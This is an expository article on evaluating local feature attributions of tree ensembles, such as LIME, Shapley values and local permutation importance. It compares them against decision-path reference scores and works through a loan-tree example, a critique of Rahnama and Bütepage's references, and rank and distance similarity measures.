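# Evaluating local feature attributions of tree ensembles without a true explanation

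## Tree ensembles, local feature attributions and the missing true explanation

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees into one prediction. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the two main kinds. Both do well on tabular data, which has one row per case, such as a patient or loan, and one column per feature. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, called tree-based models the most popular non-linear models then in use. On their three medical datasets, gradient-boosted trees beat both neural networks and linear models.

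A local feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction. A doctor who sees a high predicted risk for one patient might want one. Different methods often produce different attributions, and nobody has the true one to check them against. Evaluators therefore build a stand-in, often from the splits inside the trees, and score attributions by how closely they match it, so how informative a good score is depends on the stand-in.

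### From one tree to hundreds

A decision tree is a set of nested threshold tests. Starting at the root, each test compares one feature with a threshold and sends the case left or right to the next node, until the case reaches a leaf. The prediction is the number stored in that leaf, typically the average outcome of the training rows that ended up there. The sequence of splits from root to leaf is the decision path.

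*Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (Rahnama and Bütepage, 2022) gives an example from web search in which a tree predicts how relevant a document is to a query. The document has several dozen numerical features, most of which measure how well its text matches the query. It passes through the root and three further splits, each on a different feature, and reaches a leaf. The remaining features do not affect its path.

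Anyone can follow four splits. A random forest trains each of its $T$ trees on a random resample of the rows, usually with a random subset of features on offer at each split, and averages the results:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)$$

Boosting trains the trees in sequence. Each new tree fits the errors that the earlier ones left, and the model adds a small multiple $\eta$ of its output to the running total:

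$$f(x) = f_0 + \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)$$

A single tree from a forest is a rough version of the whole predictor, while a late tree in a boosted model only corrects the trees before it and means little by itself.

In an ensemble of 500 trees whose paths are six splits long, one prediction rests on 3,000 threshold tests. The same feature appears at many thresholds, raising the output in one tree and lowering it in another. For this reason, Lundberg and colleagues consider reporting the decision path alone unhelpful for ensembles. In *Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström accept that shallow trees can be readable but treat LambdaMART, a boosted-tree model for ranking search results, as a black box because such models often contain hundreds of trees.

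### One number per feature, for one case

An explainer takes a model $f$ and a case $x$ with $d$ features and returns a vector $\phi(f,x) = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish feature attribution from explanation in general, which also includes rules, examples and counterfactuals, and from interpretability, which is a property of the model itself. Many attributions are additive, meaning their components sum to the prediction minus a baseline.

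Global importance is a different object. As Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, define it, it depends on the model and not on any particular prediction, so every case gets the same list. The two can come apart even in a tiny model. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, train a logistic regression on the AND function, which returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. Logistic regression is a plain sum on the scale of log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and theirs comes out as

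$$0.69 + 0.422\,x_1 + 0.422\,x_2.$$

The two features are equally important globally, but for the case $(1, 0)$, Rahnama and colleagues attribute 0.422 to the first feature and 0 to the second.

This model is bad, since it gives a probability of 0.75 to the answer 1 in a case where the right answer is 0. That doesn't make the attribution worse, because an attribution is meant to describe what the model did. Faithfulness is the usual term for how well an explanation matches the model, whether or not the model is right.

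### Three explainers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME makes a large number of altered copies of the case, runs them through the model, and gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original. It then fits a linear model $g$ by minimizing

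$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $z$ is a copy, $z'$ its simplified on/off encoding, $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood. A cap on the number of features keeps $g$ short, and its coefficients are the attribution. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest on a laptop in under three seconds. They also warned that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find. Tree ensembles are awkward here, because their output is a step function: flat until some feature crosses a threshold. The coefficient that LIME finds depends on which thresholds happen to lie within the neighbourhood.

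Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the features are the players, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Add the features one at a time, record how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ joins, and average over all possible orders. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write this for $M$ features as

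$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\bigl[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\bigr],$$

where $R$ runs over the orders and $S^R$ is the set of features ahead of $i$. Collecting the orders that put the same set ahead of $i$ gives the equivalent form that Lundberg and Lee (2017) use in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

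The values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given $v$, Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the numbers add up to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute at least as much in every context. Computing Shapley values directly requires going through every subset of features, so their model-agnostic KernelSHAP estimates them from samples with a weighted regression. TreeSHAP computes them exactly for trees, in two variants that fill in the missing features differently.

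Local permutation importance (LPI) fits no substitute model at all. It replaces the value of feature $j$ in the case with values from other rows and averages the change:

$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(f(\hat{x}_k) - f(x)\bigr),$$

where $\hat{x}_k$ is the case with its $j$-th value taken from another row. Unfortunately the name covers several measures. The signed formula above is the one in the 2021 study and in its successor, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* The LambdaMART study by Rahnama and colleagues averages absolute changes instead. The original version by Casalicchio and colleagues, as *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) describes it, measures the change in prediction *error*, which requires knowing the right answer for the case. With the signed formula, replacements that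 raise the output cancel replacements that lower it, so a feature that matters a great deal in both directions can score near zero.

Shapley values and LPI with absolute changes give different scores even on a simple model. Let $f$ be the exact AND of two independent coin flips, and explain the case $(1,1)$. The expected output is 1/4 with neither input known, 1/2 with one known, and 1 with both known. The first input to become known therefore adds 1/4 and the second adds 1/2, and averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of 3/8. LPI gives each input 1/2, because replacing one input with a fresh coin flip changes the output from 1 to 0 half the time.

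Laberge and colleagues trace gaps of this kind to interactions, which are effects that depend on two or more features jointly. Shapley values split an interaction evenly among the features involved, while permutation methods credit each feature with all of it. Without interactions, the two would give attributions of the same size. But a tree that splits on one feature and then on another further down the same branch will normally have an interaction between them, so disagreement is normal for tree ensembles.

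### Why there is no list of true contributions

Neither 3/8 nor 1/2 is a mistake, which suggests that there is no single true answer to look for. Rahnama (2023) argues in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that if an evaluator could extract the true importance scores from a black-box model, the model would not be a black box and nobody would need an explainer.

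I think the problem is slightly different for tree ensembles. Every threshold and leaf can be inspected, but there is no agreed rule for turning thousands of splits into one number per feature.

Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because every method depends on choices about what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the prediction with.

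Even the logistic regression from earlier, which has two features, known weights and no interactions on the log-odds scale, has two defensible attributions for the case $(1,0)$. Crediting the features with 0.422 and 0 compares the case with an input of all zeros. When missing features come from independent background draws, the Shapley value of a feature in a linear model is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its mean, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. Over the four possible inputs both means are 1/2, so the Shapley values are $+0.211$ and $-0.211$.

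In practice, attribution methods differ widely in how they explain the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between such explanations.

### True to the model or true to the data

Correlated features raise a separate question of what the explanation should describe. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. The two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the case to explain is $(1,1)$.

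A marginal Shapley value fills in missing features with background values, regardless of the known features. Learning $x_2$ therefore never changes the expected output, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. A conditional Shapley value fills in missing features with values drawn from their distribution given the known ones. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ to 0.9, so $x_2$ gets 0.9 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second. The average is 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for $x_1$. Both pairs of attributions sum to the same prediction.

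Chen and colleagues call the marginal answer "true to the model" and the conditional answer "true to the data". They show the same difference on US health survey records, using a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index is not in the model, so it gets no credit under the marginal definition, but it gets some under the conditional one because it correlates with features that are in the model.

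Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the use. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what drove the bank's model. In their loan experiment, resetting the top-ranked features to their averages cut the predicted odds of default much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. That result was close to guaranteed, since for a linear model the marginal value is exactly how far the output moves when a feature returns to its mean. A biologist looking for genes cares more about the world than about one fitted model. In a simulation where drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

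The marginal definition also has a drawback, because it evaluates the model on combinations of values that rarely or never occur in correlated data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how this forces the model to extrapolate into regions with little or no training data. Still, faithfulness concerns the model, and in the example above changing $x_2$ never changes the model's output.

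Which features a tree-based model uses depends partly on how it happened to be trained. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, generated data in which $X_1$ alone sets the label and $X_2$ is perfectly correlated with it. In a single tree, $X_1$ had all of the global importance. In a random forest trained on the same kind of data, the importance was split 0.49 to 0.51 between the two features. Both models predicted perfectly. An explanation that credits $X_2$ would be wrong for the tree but reasonable for the forest. An evaluator who expected $X_2$ to receive zero attribution because of how the data were generated would therefore penalize a faithful explanation of the forest.

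### The blame problem

Rahnama calls this kind of confusion the blame problem, in which an explanation does badly on a test and the evaluator cannot tell whether the explanation or something else, usually the model, is at fault. Rahnama sorts evaluation methods into five families by their assumptions and finds the problem in four.

Robustness measures come in two types. Perturbation tests change the features that an explanation ranks as important and check that the prediction changes. Other measures add a little noise to the case and check that the explanation stays about the same. Rahnama's example of the first type is a photograph that an image classifier labels as an indigo bunting. LIME marks the bird's body as important, the evaluator blanks out those pixels, and the classifier still predicts a kind of bird. The test counts this result against LIME, but Rahnama attributes it to the classifier,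 whose predictions on altered images are unreliable. That reading assumes LIME was right about the body. The classifier may instead have relied on the surroundings, and the test can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Noise tests have a similar weakness. If the model's output jumps near the case, a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly too, and a tree ensemble's output can jump at any of its thresholds.

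In tests on synthetic data, the evaluator writes a rule to generate the labels, then checks whether explanations match it. But the trained model may have learned something else. Rahnama describes a benchmark in which each cluster of points has its own designated important features. One cluster's list omits the horizontal axis, even though the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates points along that axis.

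The model randomization test scrambles a model's parameters, and an explanation method passes if its explanations change. Rahnama objects that a scrambled network may still hold useful knowledge. This seems the weakest of the four cases, since the evidence for it comes from networks that learn from corrupted labels, not from networks whose weights are redrawn after training. In the last kind of evaluation, human judgement, people predict the model's output from the explanation or compare the explanation with their own reasoning. People may do badly because they know too little about the task, and a model may solve the task in a way that no person would.

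According to Rahnama, the family of evaluation methods that avoids these problems takes its reference from the explained model. In a logistic regression, each feature adds $w_j x_j$ to the log odds, so an evaluator can compare an explanation directly with those terms. This requires neither altering the case nor retraining the model, and it works whether or not the model learned the rule behind the data. Any error in the explanation therefore comes from the explainer. Rahnama concedes that success on such simple models does not guarantee success on complex ones, and that each class of model needs its own definition of the reference. In their 2023 study, Rahnama and colleagues therefore call the approach a sanity check, arguing that an explainer that fails on a simple model should not be trusted on a black box.

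Tree ensembles are complex models whose structure an evaluator can still read, so they seem to avoid the first limit. Rahnama and Bütepage use the decision path as their reference and argue that nothing else in a tree controls the predicted score. This is correct for the prediction itself. But a feature's contribution compares that prediction with what the output would have been if the feature had been different or unknown, and that alternative output depends on branches the case never entered.

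So the argument holds only if the reference is right. If it is wrong, we again can't tell what caused a poor score, because the fault could also lie in the reference. An explainer that returned the Shapley values $+0.211$ and $-0.211$ for the small logistic regression would score worse against a reference of 0.422 and 0, even though it did not misdescribe the model.

Rahnama and Bütepage themselves use two references for trees, one based on how a node-level score changes along the path and one that counts how often the path splits on each feature. For the search document described earlier, they compared two LIME-like explainers for ranking models, LIRME and EXS, by rank correlation with each reference. EXS correlated better with the first reference (0.49 to 0.40), and LIRME correlated better with the second (0.39 to 0.30). They had warned that the first reference might favour LIRME and the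 second EXS, but the results for this one document were the opposite.

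## Building a reference score from the decision path

The two references that Rahnama and Bütepage use rest on a fact about single trees: only the splits that a case passes decide which leaf it reaches. Suppose a lender trains a small tree on 100 past loans, 40 of which ended in default. Each node's value is the share of its loans that defaulted. An applicant with an income of 15 and debts of 20, both in thousands, takes this path:

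| Node on the path | Training rows | Node value | Rows on the other side of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 100 | 0.40 | |
| Income below 40 | 60 | 0.50 | 40 rows at 0.25 |
| Debt above 10 | 30 | 0.90 | 30 rows at 0.10 |
| Income below 20 | 15 | 1.00 | 15 rows at 0.80 |

The last node is a leaf, so the tree predicts a default probability of 1.00. It would predict the same for anyone with an income below 20 and debts above 10, whatever their age, job or address. If the tree also split on age among the 40 higher-income loans, age would still not appear on this applicant's path. Changing only the applicant's age would not affect the prediction, though changing age and income together might.

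The path is also short. *Interpreting random forests* (Saabas, 2014), a blog post that popularized path-based explanations, points out that a tree of depth 10 can have thousands of nodes, too many to read. A path through it has at most ten splits. *Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski et al., 2025) argues more generally that model-agnostic explainers may overlook structure that could make explanations more faithful.

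In the loan example, the path identifies income and debt as the features to credit, but not how much credit each should get. That depends on whether the evaluator uses node values, impurity or the number of splits.

### Changes in node value

Each internal node of a tree has an average output, just as each leaf does. Saabas observed that the usual textbook description, in which a tree finds the region containing the case and returns the number stored there, ignores these internal averages. Using them, we can follow the case down the tree and credit the change in expected output at each split to the feature that the split tests.

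Write the path as nodes $n_0, n_1, \dots, n_L$, where $n_0$ is the root and $n_L$ the leaf. Let $v(n)$ be the value of a node and $j_\ell$ the feature tested at $n_\ell$. The path value score of feature $j$ is

$$\phi^{\text{val}}_j(x) = \sum_{\ell:\, j_\ell = j} \bigl[v(n_{\ell+1}) - v(n_\ell)\bigr].$$

For the loan applicant, the first income split moves the value from 0.40 to 0.50, the debt split moves it to 0.90, and the second income split moves it to 1.00. Income therefore gets $0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20$ and debt gets $0.40$.

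The scores and the root value always add up to the prediction, because each intermediate node value enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$v(n_0) + \sum_j \phi^{\text{val}}_j(x) = v(n_0) + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\bigl[v(n_{\ell+1}) - v(n_\ell)\bigr] = v(n_L) = f(x).$$

Here that is $0.40 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 1.00$.

A sum that works out is weak evidence, since many other ways of dividing 0.60 between income and debt would work out too. A better argument comes from linear regression, where the individual terms of the model serve as the reference. Liang and colleagues describe a result by Klusowski and Tian which shows that a tree is also a linear regression, on variables built from its own splits. For a split $s$ that sends $N_L$ training rows left and $N_R$ right, the variable is

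$$\psi_s(x) = \frac{N_R\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ goes left}] - N_L\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ goes right}]}{\sqrt{N_L N_R}},$$

and it is zero for any row that never reaches the split. Ordinary least squares on these variables reproduces the tree's predictions. Working out the coefficient, the term for a row that goes left comes to

$$\frac{N_R\,(v_L - v_R)}{N_L + N_R} = v_L - v_{\text{parent}},$$

which is exactly the change in node value. For the first income split, it is $40 \times (0.50 - 0.25)/100 = 0.10$.

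So an evaluator who computes the path value score is collecting the terms of a linear model, much as they would for a logistic regression. But the variables in this model are not the original features. The variable for the debt split is nonzero only for applicants with incomes below 40, so it depends on income as well as debt, and giving debt the whole 0.40 is a convention.

This dependence surprised one of Saabas's readers, who had compared two houses that differed only in living area and expected every other feature to contribute the same amount for both. Instead, the number of rooms contributed −96 for one house and −44 for the other. Saabas replied that changing the value of the feature at the root can send a case into a branch that uses completely different features, which can change all the contributions.

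The idea is older than the blog post, although Lundberg and colleagues called the method an unpublished heuristic. According to the documentation of *tree explainer*, a Python package, it comes from 2011 work by Kuz'min and colleagues on regression models. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues, 2013) extended it to classifiers. Saabas arrived at it independently and released it as treeinterpreter, which supports scikit-learn's trees and random forests.

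In Lundberg and colleagues' formula for the score, each step is the change in expected output when the split's feature joins the set of features tested higher up. This matches the change in node value as long as no feature repeats on the path. In the loan tree, income is already in the set at the second income split, so a literal reading of the formula gives that split no credit. The credit for the first income split also takes the second into account, and the result is 0.15 for income and 0.45 for debt. Their verbal description, which averages the output over the training rows that pass through each node, gives 0.20 for income and 0.40 for debt.

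### Reductions in impurity

Training algorithms choose splits that separate the outcomes, not splits that move the output furthest for one case. They measure the separation with impurity, which is zero when all outcomes in a node are the same and grows as they become more mixed. For two classes with shares $p$ and $1-p$, the Gini impurity is $2p(1-p)$. Entropy is another common choice for classification, and variance is the usual one for regression.

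The standard global importance for tree ensembles, mean decrease in impurity (MDI), adds up the impurity reductions at all the splits on a feature. At a node $n$ with children $n_L$ and $n_R$, the reduction is

$$\Delta i(n) = i(n) - \frac{N(n_L)}{N(n)}\,i(n_L) - \frac{N(n_R)}{N(n)}\,i(n_R),$$

where $N$ counts training rows. MDI weights each reduction by the share of all training rows that reach the node.

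Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, adapted this to single cases. Their local score, here called the path impurity score, is

$$\phi^{\text{imp}}_j(x) = \sum_{\ell:\, j_\ell = j} \bigl[i(n_\ell) - i(n_{\ell+1})\bigr]$$

for one tree. It subtracts the impurity of the child that the case enters, with no weight. The other child plays no part.

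The four nodes on the applicant's path have Gini impurities of 0.48, 0.50, 0.18 and 0. Income gets $(0.48 - 0.50) + (0.18 - 0) = 0.16$, and debt gets $0.50 - 0.18 = 0.32$. These scores also telescope, but they sum to the root's impurity minus the leaf's, 0.48, rather than to the prediction. With entropy instead of Gini, income gets 0.44 and debt gets 0.53, so debt's lead shrinks considerably.

Mistakenly using the weighted average of both children would change the Gini result. The income splits would score 0.03 and 0.02, for a total of 0.05 instead of 0.16. Debt would stay at 0.32 because its two children are equally mixed. The weighted version also can't be negative, whereas Sutera and colleagues' score can. The first income split scores −0.02 because it moves the applicant from a group with 40% defaults to a more mixed one with 50%. Sutera and colleagues interpret a negative score as a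 sign that the feature helps to predict other cases. That fits here, since the 40 loans on the other side of the split have a Gini impurity of only 0.375.

### Counts of splits

Rahnama and Bütepage worried that a feature used at many splits could score low if each split changed little. They therefore added a reference that ignores the size of the changes. Counting splits was already a way of measuring global importance: Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, mention that the boosting library XGBoost offers it. Rahnama and Bütepage applied it to single cases. The path frequency score is the share of splits on the path that test a feature:

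$$\phi^{\text{freq}}_j(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\mathbf{1}[j_\ell = j].$$

The applicant's path tests income twice and debt once, so income gets 2/3 and debt gets 1/3. Path value scores, rescaled to sum to 1, give income 1/3 and debt 2/3. The two references rank the features in opposite orders, so an explainer's ranking can match at most one of them.

Frequencies always sum to 1, whatever the tree predicts. Adding them to the root value gives 1.40 here, which is too large to be a probability. Rahnama and Bütepage acknowledge that the frequencies do not add up to the predicted score.

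### All four leaves of the loan tree

Suppose the tree has no further splits on the sides that the applicant did not take. It then has four leaves, and these are the scores for a case in each:

| Leaf | Rows | Prediction | Path value: income, debt | Path impurity (Gini): income, debt | Path frequency: income, debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 20, debt above 10 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.16, 0.32 | 0.67, 0.33 |
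| Income 20 to 40, debt above 10 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.00, 0.40 | −0.16, 0.32 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Income below 40, debt below 10 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.10, −0.40 | −0.02, 0.32 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Income above 40 | 40 | 0.25 | −0.15, 0.00 | 0.105, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |

The debt split separates borrowers into one group with a 90% default rate and another with a 10% rate. Path value gives debt $+0.40$ in the first group and $-0.40$ in the second. Path impurity gives it 0.32 in both, because a group with 10% defaults is as uniform as one with 90%. A positive impurity score means that the feature made the outcome more certain, whether it raised or lowered the prediction. An evaluator who compares signed explanations with this score would penalize an explainer for correctly reporting that low debt reduced the predicted risk.

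For borrowers with incomes between 20 and 40 and high debts, income has a path value score of zero because the two income splits raise the node value by 0.10 and then lower it by 0.10. Income still affects their prediction, which would rise from 0.80 to 1.00 if their income fell below 20. The frequency score for income is nonzero, but these borrowers have the same frequency scores as the applicant in the first row, whose prediction is different.

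In regression trees, the impurity score also depends on the variance of the outcomes in each node. A node in which every outcome is 50 has the same predicted value as a node in which half the outcomes are 0 and half are 100, but their variances are very different. When the model's outputs are the same in both cases, a model-agnostic explainer cannot detect the difference. Sutera and colleagues regard their scores as describing the data distribution more than the model. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the scores an odd reference for faithfulness.

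MDI can't show which local score is right, because it can be derived from either one. Sutera and colleagues show that averaging the path impurity score over the training rows gives MDI exactly. In the loan tree, the averages are 0.036 for income and 0.192 for debt. Li and colleagues prove that multiplying each training row's path value score by its actual outcome and averaging the products gives MDI with variance as the impurity. The results are 0.018 and 0.096, half as large because the Gini impurity of a yes-or-no outcome is twice its variance.

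### From one tree to an ensemble

A random forest averages its trees, so the path value scores of a forest are averages too. If $\phi_j^{(t)}$ is the score of feature $j$ in tree $t$, then

$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi_j^{(t)}(x),$$

and the prediction equals the average root value plus the sum of these scores.

A boosted model adds its trees to a starting value, so its scores must be sums:

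$$\phi_j(x) = \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi_j^{(t)}(x), \qquad f(x) = f_0 + \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(\text{root}) + \sum_j \phi_j(x).$$

A commenter on Saabas's post made this correction, and Lundberg and colleagues define the score for sums of trees in the same way. If a classifier's trees add up to log odds, the scores are also in log odds. The explanation library ELI5 applies Saabas's idea to XGBoost models. *Unpack Local Model Interpretation for GBDT* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) proposes one procedure for computing feature contributions in any version of gradient-boosted trees.

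Rahnama and Bütepage average over the trees even for boosting. Their boosted model has three trees, so every path value score is a third of what it should be. This doesn't affect the order of the features or any rank correlation, but the sum of the scores no longer matches the prediction, and a distance between an explanation and the raw scores would change.

Boosting complicates the choice of node values because many libraries use L2 regularization, which shrinks leaf outputs toward zero. With squared error and a penalty of $\lambda$, a leaf with $n$ rows whose errors sum to $R$ outputs $R/(n+\lambda)$ instead of the average $R/n$. With $\lambda = 1$, a split that sends one row with an error of 2 to the left and three rows with errors of 0 to the right gives leaf outputs of 1 and 0. The parent's value could be the average output of its four rows, which is 0.25, or the output it would have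 had as a leaf, which is $2/5 = 0.40$. The left row's score is 0.75 with the first value and 0.60 with the second, and both scores are additive.

Sun (2022), in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, objects that neither Saabas's method nor TreeSHAP accounts for this part of training. Sun proposes an attribution whose inner product with the training labels essentially equals the tree's total gain, the total improvement from its splits. This resembles Li and colleagues' result for MDI but applies to trees with shrunken leaves.

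Sutera and colleagues compute the path impurity score by averaging over the trees. This average has a clear meaning in a random forest because all the trees predict the same outcome. In a boosted model, the impurities in a later tree measure how much the remaining errors vary, so the total of the reductions does not measure how much the paths reduced uncertainty about default.

A path frequency score depends on how the trees are weighted. Suppose one tree's path has a single split, on income, and another tree's path has four splits, one of them on income. Averaging income's share of the splits across the two trees, as Rahnama and Bütepage do, gives $(1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625$. Pooling the splits first would give $2/5 = 0.40$. Both methods ignore how much each tree changes the output, so a late boosted tree that moves it by a thousandth counts as much as an early tree that moves it by a third. The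 path value score automatically weights trees by their effect.

### When impurity scores are Shapley values

Path scores would be more credible as references if they had the guarantees of Shapley values. Sutera and colleagues prove that impurity scores have these guarantees under demanding conditions. The proof assumes that all features and the outcome are categorical, and that each split makes one branch for every category of its feature. It also assumes that the algorithm picks the feature for each split at random, without looking at the outcome, and keeps splitting until the tree is fully developed. The result holds as the number of trees and the number of training rows both go to infinity. The main proof measures impurity with entropy, and an appendix extends the result to the Gini index and, for regression, to variance.

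Under these conditions, the MDI of a feature is its Shapley value in a game where a set of features $S$ is worth the information it carries about the outcome, $v(S) = I(Y; X_S)$. The path impurity score is the Shapley value for the local game

$$v_x(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S = x_S),$$

which measures how much uncertainty about the outcome disappears when we learn the case's values for the features in $S$. Here $H$ is entropy.

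The reason is fairly simple. A path in such a tree reveals the features of a case one at a time, in random order. The probability that it tests exactly the features in $S$ and then feature $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{p}{|S|}\,(p-|S|)} = \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!},$$

where $p$ is the number of features. This is the weight in the Shapley formula, so averaging over infinitely many trees amounts to averaging over all orders.

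Ordinary random forests break almost all of the conditions. They have finitely many trees and training rows, split numerical features at thresholds, and choose the best of several candidate features at each split. When the number of candidates, $K$, is larger than 1, a strong feature can keep a weaker one from being chosen, which Sutera and colleagues call masking. Even with masking, if the other conditions hold, the scores still sum to the total reduction in uncertainty and an irrelevant feature still gets zero. But features that carry the same information can get different scores, and a feature can lose importance when it becomes more informative.

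Sutera and colleagues show the last problem with two binary features and two outcomes. $X_1$ carries more information about $Y_1$ than about $Y_2$, both by itself (0.091 against 0.002 bits) and when $X_2$ is known (0.269 against 0.243). With $K = 2$, the tree for $Y_1$ splits on $X_1$ first and gives it an MDI of 0.091. The tree for $Y_2$ splits on $X_2$ first and on $X_1$ second, which gives $X_1$ an MDI of 0.243. So $X_1$ appears more important for $Y_2$, even though it carries more information about $Y_1$. Averaging over both orders, as totally random trees would, gives 0.18 for $Y_1$ and 0.12 for $Y_2$, which ranks the two outcomes correctly.

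Lundberg and colleagues give a parallel theorem for path value scores. With binary features and infinitely many totally random, fully developed trees, these scores equal the Shapley values of the model's conditional expected output. They note that ensembles in practice are not infinite, random or fully developed. Even in the ideal case, the impurity and value scores need not agree because the two theorems concern different games. The impurity score divides up a reduction in uncertainty, while the value score divides up a prediction.

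Path impurity scores often correlate closely with TreeSHAP scores when the trees are random. Sutera and colleagues compared the two on six datasets, using forests of 1,000 totally randomized trees. On a complete set of the ten digits of a seven-segment display, where every feature is binary, the average correlation was 1.000. On the other five datasets, it ranged from 0.88 to 0.99. But roughly 1% to 10% of cases, depending on the dataset, had essentially uncorrelated scores. Sutera and colleagues suggest this may be because TreeSHAP explained the probability of one class, while the impurity score covers uncertainty over all classes.

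### A node-value score under the name "impurity"

Rahnama and Bütepage call their first reference "impurity", but it measures changes in node value. They take it from Saabas and state that the scores and the average outcome add up to the prediction, which is true of node values but not of impurities. The caption of their tree diagram also calls the node values impurity values. Their "impurity" results are therefore results for the path value score and do not apply to Sutera and colleagues' measure.

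Their worked example, the search document with four splits on its path, also contains an arithmetic error. The node values are 0.375, 0.606, 0.532 and 0.589. The changes between consecutive nodes are $+0.231$, $-0.074$ and $+0.057$, which correctly add up to the difference between 0.375 and 0.589. But the example scores four features, and it uses the step from 0.606 to 0.532 for two of them. Adding the four printed scores to the root value therefore gives 0.515 instead of 0.589, because $-0.074$ is counted twice.

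A possible cause is their rule that excludes leaf nodes from the calculation. A path with four splits has five nodes, and without the leaf only three changes are left for four features. The rule also contradicts their statement that the scores add up to the prediction. In the loan tree, leaving out the leaf would drop the second income split, so income would get 0.10 instead of 0.20 and the total would be 0.90. If Rahnama and Bütepage used the printed scores to evaluate LIRME and EXS on this document, the rank correlations they report for it against this reference are unreliable too. Anyone who uses the reference should compute it from Saabas's definition, with the leaf included.

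## Comparing explanations with decision-path scores: measures and results

Each case has two lists of scores, one from the explainer and one from the decision path, and a similarity measure combines them into a single grade. That grade depends heavily on which measure the evaluator chooses and how it treats the many zeros that the decision-path list typically contains.

### Measures of similarity

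Spearman's rank correlation replaces every number with its rank and then computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. If no two features share a rank, this simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i}(R_i - Q_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $R_i$ and $Q_i$ are the ranks of feature $i$ in the explanation and the reference. Kendall's $\tau$ goes through all pairs of features. It counts the pairs that both lists put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$):

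$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's and Spearman's rank correlations both run from −1 to 1. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prefers Kendall's for individual explanations because it is more sensitive to local swaps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that Kendall's values also tend to be smaller than Spearman's, so a Kendall correlation of 0.5 in one study is not necessarily worse than a Spearman correlation of 0.6 in another.

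Euclidean distance and cosine similarity use the numbers themselves. For an explanation $\phi$ and a reference $r$, they are

$$\|\phi - r\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\phi_i - r_i)^2}, \qquad \cos(\phi, r) = \frac{\sum_i \phi_i r_i}{\|\phi\|\,\|r\|}.$$

The last measure, top-K AUC, measures how well the explanation identifies the $K$ features with the largest absolute reference scores. It is the probability that the explanation ranks a random one of these features above a random other feature, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

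Suppose the reference for three features is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). Explanation A is (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) and explanation B is (0.50, 0.24, 0.26).

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Kendall | 1 | 0.33 | A |
| Top-2 AUC | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 0.181 | 0.085 | B |
| Cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.99 | B |

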